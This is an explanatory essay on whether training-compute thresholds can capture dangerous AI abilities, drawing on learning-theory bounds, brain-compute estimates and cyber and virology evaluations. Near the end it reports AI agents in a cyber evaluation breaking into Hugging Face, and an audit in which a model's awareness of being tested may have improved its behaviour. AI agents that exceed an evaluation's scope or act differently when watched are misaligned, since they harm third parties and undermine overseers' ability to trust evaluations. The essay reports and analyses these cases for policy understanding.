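A task can require few examples and little storage and still be very slow to learn. The standard example is parity. There are n switches, and only some of them count. The answer is "odd" if an odd number of the switches that count are on, and "even" otherwise. The learner sees examples of switch settings with their answers and has to work out which switches count.

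With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible rules. A learner who knows some algebra can find the right one easily, because each example gives an equation in 100 unknowns. Slightly more than 100 examples are normally enough to determine the unknowns, and solving the equations by Gaussian elimination takes about a million operations.

A learner that sees only averages does far worse. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner never sees individual examples. It asks for the average of some quantity over all examples and receives an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, gives the main theorem. If the possible rules include D that are almost uncorrelated with one another, then doing even slightly better than chance takes at least

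(Dτ² − 1)/2 queries

Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all switch settings, so all 2¹⁰⁰ of them count towards D. With a tolerance of 0.001, the learner needs at least 6 × 10²³ queries. A guess that includes 49 of the 50 switches that matter still matches the true answers only half the time, no better than a coin toss.

This matters for neural networks because they usually correct their weights at each step using a gradient, which is an average over many examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains that any method that relies on approximate gradients is a statistical-query method, so the bound applies to it. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of ordinary network on parities in which only k of the n switches count. The number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple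 of k, close to the theoretical minimum. The number of possible combinations rises quickly with k, from 19,600 for 3 switches out of 50 to about 10 billion for 10.

The bound disappears if the training data include intermediate steps. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) broke a parity into a tree of small problems, where the model combines the relevant switches in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single update if the training data show the correct result at every step. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a similar model first learns with the steps written out. Training then removes them a few at a time until the model gives the answer directly.

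A method that learns easily from worked solutions can therefore be practically unable to learn from answers alone. Textbooks, commented code and the reasoning of stronger models all contain worked solutions. Kim and Suzuki also mention that a network trained on individual examples, without averaging, can in theory learn parity efficiently, since it can imitate Gaussian elimination. The statistical-query bound will always hold for one family of methods, but developers can use methods outside that family.

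Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any learner that sees parity examples one at a time and has less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples. Gaussian elimination needs about n examples and roughly n² bits of memory. A learner can get by with little more than n bits if it tries every rule in turn, but this takes an exponential number of examples. Raz's bound implies that no efficient method can use much less memory than Gaussian elimination.

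For 1,000 switches, n²/25 is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. A parity problem would need about 4 million switches to exceed the memory of a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. The proof also assumes that the learner can revisit only the examples it has stored, but developers keep their training data on disk and can read it as often as they like. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a weaker bound for learners that go through the examples twice. Raz explains that the known limits on ordinary computation, in which the input stays available, are much weaker than the limit for a stream.

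### The shortest program with the ability

Another approach is to ask how long a program must be to have the ability, regardless of how it was written. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits require a program about as long as the digits themselves. By analogy, one could define the description length of an ability as the length of the shortest program that passes a given test of it.

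Any working program gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. Morris and colleagues mention a model of 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes, so everything that model can do has a description of at most about 32 gigabytes, plus the code to run it. They also note that no program can calculate the minimum length, called Kolmogorov complexity, in general.

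Suppose that a program 10,000 bits long could calculate the complexity of any string. Someone could add a few lines that go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. The extended program, perhaps 11,000 bits long, would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

Showing that no shorter program passes the test for an ability would also require trying all the shorter programs. Some of them would run forever, and no method can always identify those in advance. A time limit would make the search finite, but there would still be too many programs to try. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, and a 32-gigabyte model is 256 billion bits long.

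The definition also needs a time limit. Without one, a very short program can pass any test whose answers a computer can check, by generating every possible answer until one is right. Such a program has the ability only in the sense that an untrained model with unlimited attempts does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure for observers with limited compute, "epiplexity", which is the amount of structure such an observer can extract from data, as opposed to the part that looks random. But the paper stresses that extracting this structure does not guarantee success on any specific task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

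Even if we knew an ability's description length, we could not calculate the training compute from it alone. If the shortest program for the ability were L bits long, someone who knew the program could type it in, while someone searching blindly might have to try 2ᴸ programs. Real training lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on how good the training method is.

### Why no theorem gives a floor for a dangerous ability

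A mathematician can prove that a task needs a certain amount of compute only if the task's definition specifies every possible input and which outputs count as correct. Nobody can write such a definition for "substantial help with biological weapons", because whether an answer helps depends on who receives it, their laboratory and what other information they have.

Hacking looks more promising. One could define the task as determining, for any program, whether some input makes the program write to memory it should not touch. This definition is too broad, because Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program, however much compute it uses. Security researchers still find such flaws regularly, because they examine programs that people have written for ordinary purposes. Nobody knows the minimum compute for this narrower task, which is the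 one that matters, because "programs that people write" has no mathematical definition.

The same gap affects the PAC and parity bounds, which hold because some mailbox, or some choice of switches, is as hard as possible for the learner. Natural data contain many regularities that a learner can exploit, and the success of the fitted scaling law is evidence that more data and parameters bring steady gains on ordinary text. A theorem about natural data would need a precise account of those regularities, which does not exist.

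Even if someone defined a dangerous task exactly, proving that it needs a lot of computation would be extremely hard. Such proofs usually model computation as a circuit of two-input logic gates. Almost every function of n bits needs a circuit of exponential size, but mathematicians have struggled to prove this of any particular function. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), the best published lower bound for an explicit function is about 3.1n gates, and a recent preprint raises it to 3.5n. For a million-bit input, that is a minimum of 3.5 million gates. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) notes that nobody can name a function in NP (the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly) that needs even 10n gates.

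AI has begun to change this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about computing with additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the number of these operations needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of n. The next day, Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI had shown that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4, with a matching lower bound.

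The second result is more relevant than most because training a transformer consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but it doesn't support a high compute floor. The 6ND formula is based on the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, in which the number of operations grows as n³. For n = 10,000, n³ is 10¹² and n to the power 9/4 is 10⁹, a thousand times less. The theoretical method may have constant factors too large for practical use, but it shows that the arithmetic of today's training is not at a proven minimum. There is also no theorem that requires a learner to multiply matrices.

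These bounds also describe how the required resources grow as problems get larger, but they leave out constant factors, so they don't give a number for any particular size. A regulator could not use even a proof that P ≠ NP to determine whether an ability needs 10²² or 10²⁶ FLOP.

Where proofs are missing, computer scientists often rely on assumptions about which problems are hard. Parity becomes such a problem if some of the answers in the examples are wrong, because a few false equations ruin Gaussian elimination. Reyzin reports a wide belief that noisy parity has no efficient algorithm, and cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes based on variants of it. As a caution about such assumptions, in October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, two long-standing assumptions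 about minimum running times, with an algorithm that Claude had discovered. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, after which Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. (The VP ≠ VNP proofs brought it back up to 96%.)

### Learning an ability and possessing it

A bound on learning limits someone who has to discover how to do something, but not someone who receives the result. For example, a statistical-query learner with a tolerance of 0.001 needs more than 10²³ queries to find the parity rule for 100 switches, but once found, the rule fits in 100 bits, one for each switch. Reyzin shows that a simple machine with 2n + 1 states for n switches, or 201 here, can apply the rule by reading the switches one by one and tracking whether the count so far is odd or even.

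Model weights can likewise be copied without repeating the training that produced them. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, but copying its 32 gigabytes of weights over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 43 minutes.

Developers can also give a system an ability by programming it directly, which, like copying, requires no learning from data. A pocket calculator can do arithmetic because engineers knew the rules and built them in. Nobody yet knows how to write down the rules for most dangerous abilities, so developers train models instead. That could change if researchers learn to extract the rules from a trained model and turn them into a compact program.

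The storage bound is the only one of these limits that still applies to a copy. If an ability depends on 10¹⁰ bits of random facts, every copy must contain those bits or have a way to look them up. Storing them takes at least 1.25 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The owner also needs a chip to run the model. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters on each token, so at 2 operations per parameter a 10,000-token answer takes about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP. A single A100 could do that much arithmetic in a fifth of a second.

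## The human brain as an estimate of how little compute can suffice

The human brain offers an upper limit on the compute floor for dangerous abilities, while learning theory gives no useful lower limit. People learn to do research, write software and plan ahead with a finite amount of brain activity, so the absolute floor for human-level ability can't be higher than the FLOP it would take to reproduce what a brain does while it learns. The best-known estimate is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, though nobody yet knows how to train a machine the way a brain learns.

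### From nerve cells to FLOP

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any mental task a person can. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the number.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the "mechanistic" method, which counts signals between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. A typical neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. A simple model of one spike's effect on the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the details matter, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks that learning probably fits within the same range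 and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower, probably add little.

| Method | Basis | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes crossing synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, visual cortex | Image-recognition software, scaled up to a whole brain | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Software models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The least energy that erasing information can take, given the brain's 20 watts | About 7 × 10²¹ at most |
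| Communication | How fast the brain moves information, compared with computers | About 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The functional estimates depend heavily on guesswork. An efficient image-recognition network needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would use 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to keep up. Scaling this figure to a whole brain requires what Carlsmith calls "very made-up" guesses about what share of the brain does comparable work and how much better the brain does it.

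Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. Both figures are estimates of how much compute is enough. In a summary of the report, Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge but not the fewest that would work.

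A person takes roughly 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying by that gives a total for a lifetime of learning:

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP over 10⁹ seconds | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | The start of monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | MIRI's proposed cap |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | The American state laws |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | None (10,000 times the American figure) |

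At the price Magic paid for its training runs, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $3 million. If there is a floor for general ability, it therefore need not lie above today's thresholds. It would lie above them only if reproducing the brain's work takes far more FLOP than Carlsmith thinks likely and no other method uses less compute. But this applies only to the absolute floor, not the from-scratch floor, and Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create.

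### From one lifetime to the whole of evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% to 30% a year. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses six biological comparisons, or anchors. The estimates assume 2020 algorithms, and the last column shows how likely Cotra thought each anchor was to be right.

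| Anchor | What training resembles | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up, with a 1,000-fold allowance for worse methods | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the genome, on tasks of several years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
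| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough.

The neural-network anchors exceed the lifetime anchor because they assume that machines will go on needing far more examples than people do. Cotra calculated the compute as

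training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

A network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the number of training examples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. If the model learns only from the outcomes of year-long projects, each example takes about a million times as much compute as one from a half-minute task.

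To estimate how much computation evolution used, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ tiny animals were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system doing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra thought developers could use much less, since natural populations were far larger than an efficient search needs and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is as much as the world's animals did in a hundredth of a second under Cotra's assumptions.

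The gap between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ comes mostly from whether a developer has to repeat evolution's search for a good learner or can start with one.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because companies could already afford training runs of that size, so if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, somebody would probably have built something transformative. Steven Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that a company can't use a learning algorithm nobody has discovered. Cotra's argument has also weakened since 2020, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models have a great deal of commercially valuable ability and were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a range where Cotra had seen little sign of such ability.

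Better methods lower the other anchors too. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen tenfold a year, a task that required 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 requires about 10²⁵ in 2026. If it has fallen threefold a year, the same task requires about 10²⁸.

### How much text a person needs

Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens. That is more than 200,000 times as much text, even after accounting for tokens being a little shorter than words.

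The brain uses far less text than DeepSeek, but that doesn't mean it needs less compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a child's brain does about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in ten years, or 3 × 10¹⁵ for each of 100 million words. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10¹¹ for each token. On these figures, the brain uses about 10,000 times as much compute per word, though much of that goes to seeing, moving and everything else a child does.

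Researchers have had some success in moving machines in the same direction. The BabyLM Challenge limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words, which they may go through up to ten times, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that it does not limit FLOP. On the challenge's own language tests, the winners of the first round, in 2023, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Those tests don't measure whether a model can write software.

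Kim and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), studied training with fixed data and unlimited compute. They combined repeated passes over the text, strong penalties against memorising it, larger models, and ensembles, in which several models' predictions are averaged. With 200 million tokens, this combination matched a standard method that had 5.17 times as much data. They then distilled the ensemble into a model an eighth of the size that kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

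The Slowrun benchmark takes the idea further by fixing the training data at 100 million tokens of web text and leaving compute almost unlimited (*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026). The best figures come from *q0* (2026), a method that trains on the text hundreds of times, saving many versions of the model and combining them. It needs 12.9 times less data than the baseline to reach the same loss, and 16 times less to reach the same average score on other tests.

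That narrows the gap by about one order of magnitude, out of more than five. These methods also save data by using more compute, so they reduce the text a developer needs but don't lower the compute floor. They would help most in fields where little has been written.

### What evolution and the senses add

Cotra suggests that babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language. If so, part of the brain's training happened during evolution, and the lifetime compute figure leaves it out.

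Evolution could have passed on only a limited amount this way, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and has to specify the whole body. At one byte per parameter, V4 Pro's weights take up about 2,000 times as much space. So most of what adults know must come from experience, and what they inherit must be mostly a way of learning, plus some head starts. However, the genome's size doesn't show how much searching a developer would need to find an equivalent.

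People also learn by acting on the world and through several senses at once. If that is essential, text alone might never be enough, and a robot can't practise much faster than real time. The BabyLM organisers have tested milder versions of this. In one entry, *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small model wrote stories and learned from a larger model's grades. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry that learned through interaction outperformed the text-only entries, and none that also used images outperformed the organisers' baselines. This is weak evidence, since learning from graded stories is very different from handling objects. Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual environments to supply most of what is needed, with a little real-world practice at the end. He points out that people pick up virtual reality quickly after a lifetime in the real world.

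### Whether FLOP are the right unit

Carlsmith estimates how much compute a computer would need to perform the same tasks as the brain, so it doesn't matter that neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. But he assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which in practice may be harder to provide than FLOP.

In the comments on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one reader argues that ordinary chips, which are built for dense tables of numbers, would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, because the brain's connections are sparse and most of the work would be multiplying zeros. Another reader, a computer engineer, gets 6.8 × 10¹⁶ by assuming that 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each update 1,000 times a second. Memory is the bigger problem in that calculation, since the connections would fill 68 terabytes, and the engineer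 estimates that the hardware would cost perhaps $50 million. Over 10⁹ seconds, both figures raise the lifetime total to about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is around the American threshold but not clearly above it.

### Estimates below the brain's

Byrnes thinks even Carlsmith's central figure is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes takes the lower estimates for synapses and spikes, allows 1 FLOP per spike, and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit for running an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. A machine doesn't need to copy neurons one by one. A laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes also mentions that a near-perfect emulator of a 1990 Nintendo console needed a computer with 1,000 times the console's clock speed, while rougher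 emulators ran the same games on 1990s PCs.

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming graphics card from early 2023 could run such an AI at human speed, once people had spent a few years improving the algorithm. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 20 years of learning comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand of those cards could do that in nine days if the work could be divided perfectly.

Byrnes acknowledges weaknesses in the argument, which depends on an algorithm that nobody has. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes also has no good explanation for why training a person takes only about 20 times as much compute as a year of that person's work, while the ratio for AI is several hundred million by one estimate.

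Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how far AI training methods are from the best possible. They assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research fully would take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, four orders of magnitude more than a human brain uses in a lifetime. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap between AI training and human learning at two to six orders of magnitude. They then guessed that human learning is another four to ten orders of magnitude short of the limit, because people spend much of their time on irrelevant things, learn from poor material and have brains made of slow parts.

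Those four to ten orders of magnitude cannot simply be subtracted from 10²⁴ FLOP. Subtracting ten would leave 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an A100 can do in a third of a second. Davidson and Houlden mean that better methods could produce a far more capable system with the same compute. They expect much smaller reductions in the compute needed for the same ability.

One part of their estimate does concern reaching the same ability with less compute, but it is hard to believe. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ seconds of experience. If we treat synapses as parameters and seconds as tokens, and apply the Chinchilla rule, a smaller model trained on more data could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By the same rule, that model would have about 500 million parameters and train on 10 billion tokens, for around $100. Developers have trained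 many models of that size, and none comes close to human ability. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may scale quite differently from transformers. A second of experience also surely contains more information than a token.

### Human-level ability and danger

All these figures concern abilities as broad as a person's, and a dangerous system may not need that breadth. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observes that a computer can play chess much better than any human with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Christiano thinks that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. If finding software vulnerabilities is at all like chess, the compute floor for it could be far below 10²⁴ FLOP.

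Human-level ability is also not enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. Billions of people have it, but very few could make a biological weapon even if they wanted to. A machine with an expert's skills would differ from a human expert mainly because its owner could copy it. If it ran on as many FLOP per second as a brain and learned as efficiently as one, the chips that trained it in three months could run about 130 copies at human speed.

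## Dangerous capabilities found in models below the thresholds

Models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can now do many hacking tasks about as well as the best closed models could six months earlier. The evidence in biology is weaker. A model that probably took less than 10²⁶ FLOP outscored virologists on written questions, but novices who used models of that generation in a laboratory trial did no better overall than novices with only the internet.

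### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish said that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is credible because Anthropic knows the true figures. The count includes post-training, but it's less clear whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A rival with only 10²⁶ FLOP in total probably couldn't have produced the same models.

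The word "most" also allows exceptions. In the comments on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement could be true even if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably took more than that too, which would leave Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, below the threshold. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. This comes to 27 trillion tokens and, by the 6ND formula, 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP.

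Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. If Opus 5.5 was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold misses a model two points below the top score. If only the Opus 4 models were, it misses models that were at or near the frontier when they came out but have since fallen behind.

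Anthropic had hinted at this earlier. In a note reproduced by Willison (2025), the business professor Ethan Mollick says the company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI expected models to grow across the industry. It identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and projected about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027. McCandlish's figures suggest that such estimates are too high for Anthropic. They may be closer for other companies, since McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

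Kaplan thinks that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even without limiting the pace of its internal research. When he made this forecast, his company, Anthropic, was arguing for a lower legal threshold, though it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

Less compute did not make the Claude models better behaved either. Anthropic ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have made it behave better.

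In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that the regulations did not cover this incident because they relied on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone. This implies that the models responsible were below the threshold, but OpenAI has not published their training compute.

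Compute may not be the only reason the law did not apply. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 is narrower than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, regards the gap as a mistake. A break-in that hurt nobody might not have met the law's definition of catastrophic risk even if the models had taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The incident shows that AI agents can break into a real company, but it is poor evidence of how little training compute that takes.

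### Hacking ability below 10²⁵ FLOP

Better evidence comes from models whose developers publish enough to estimate their compute. Two such models are DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined both in mid-2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

DeepSeek's published files give V4 Pro's pretraining compute, but GLM-5.2's must be inferred. Zhipu's report on GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The numbering suggests but does not prove that Zhipu built GLM-5.2 on the same base model. If it did, GLM-5.2's pretraining took about the same amount of compute.

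AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, figuring out how a compiled program works, and attacking cryptography. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest typically need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

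| Model | Pretraining compute | Separate tasks | 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | About 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (inferred) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |

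GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro on both tests, probably with less pretraining compute. In the network attack, it matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer simulated networks to test on.

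V4 Pro is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if one counts pretraining alone. Another 3% would take it past the threshold, and the EU also counts compute used for post-training and synthetic data. The 6ND formula also leaves out some pretraining compute. V4 Pro is therefore quite likely above the EU's threshold, though far below the American one. GLM-5.2 is further below 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is the better example of strong hacking ability under the EU's threshold.

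These models are cheap to run. A network attack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, V4 Pro needs at most 10¹⁹ FLOP for such a run, about a millionth of its pretraining compute. The models' safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the models' capabilities because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

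AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has grown again.

They also don't show how large a gap in ability a delay of that length represents. Six to seven months before October was March or April 2026. In April, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model that matches the frontier of March could therefore be much weaker than one that matches the frontier of late April. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

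Mythos Preview provides some support for the American threshold. If Nesov and Greenblatt are roughly right, one of the largest capability jumps on record came from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which the threshold would have caught. But Nesov also estimates that methods introduced at Anthropic later in 2026 are equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with those methods could match it with about 10²⁶.

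Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on software in everyday use. Browser developers often publish the source code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so anyone who understands the fix can learn of a flaw that is still exploitable. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from a victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the test as controlled and the attacks as autonomous, and note that Firefox has more than 200 million users.

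Turning a fix into an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look. But it used to take a skilled person, and most of its value comes from doing it quickly, since the attack stops working once users update. If GLM-5.3 also shares GLM-5's base model, this ability needs no more than about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining.

The same models are useful to defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence because closed models had failed it, according to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. Claude Fable 5's safeguards also flagged a request from the newsletter's team to scan the team's software for security flaws.

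### Language models and virology

Biology has no counterpart to AISI's hacking comparison, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its results. The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images, about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Its designers wanted to test practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the test.

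OpenAI has not disclosed o3's training compute. The model's pretraining loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's, and Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4o was trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so o3 was probably below the American threshold and above the EU's.

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The original model took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The retrained version did worse than o3 in both fields and slightly better than some other open-weight models in biology. OpenAI was testing its own product and had a reason to hope for a reassuring result, but this test does address what someone could do with the weights, which an ordinary test of the released model does not.

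A year later, the gap to the frontier was still small. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, that found GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The model did not refuse any of the offensive hacking tasks or any of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

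### Sequence models and the 10²³ threshold

Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a protein model from 2024, with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the 6ND formula gives a training compute of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both models used well over the order's threshold but less than those of the EU and the American states. Arc released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

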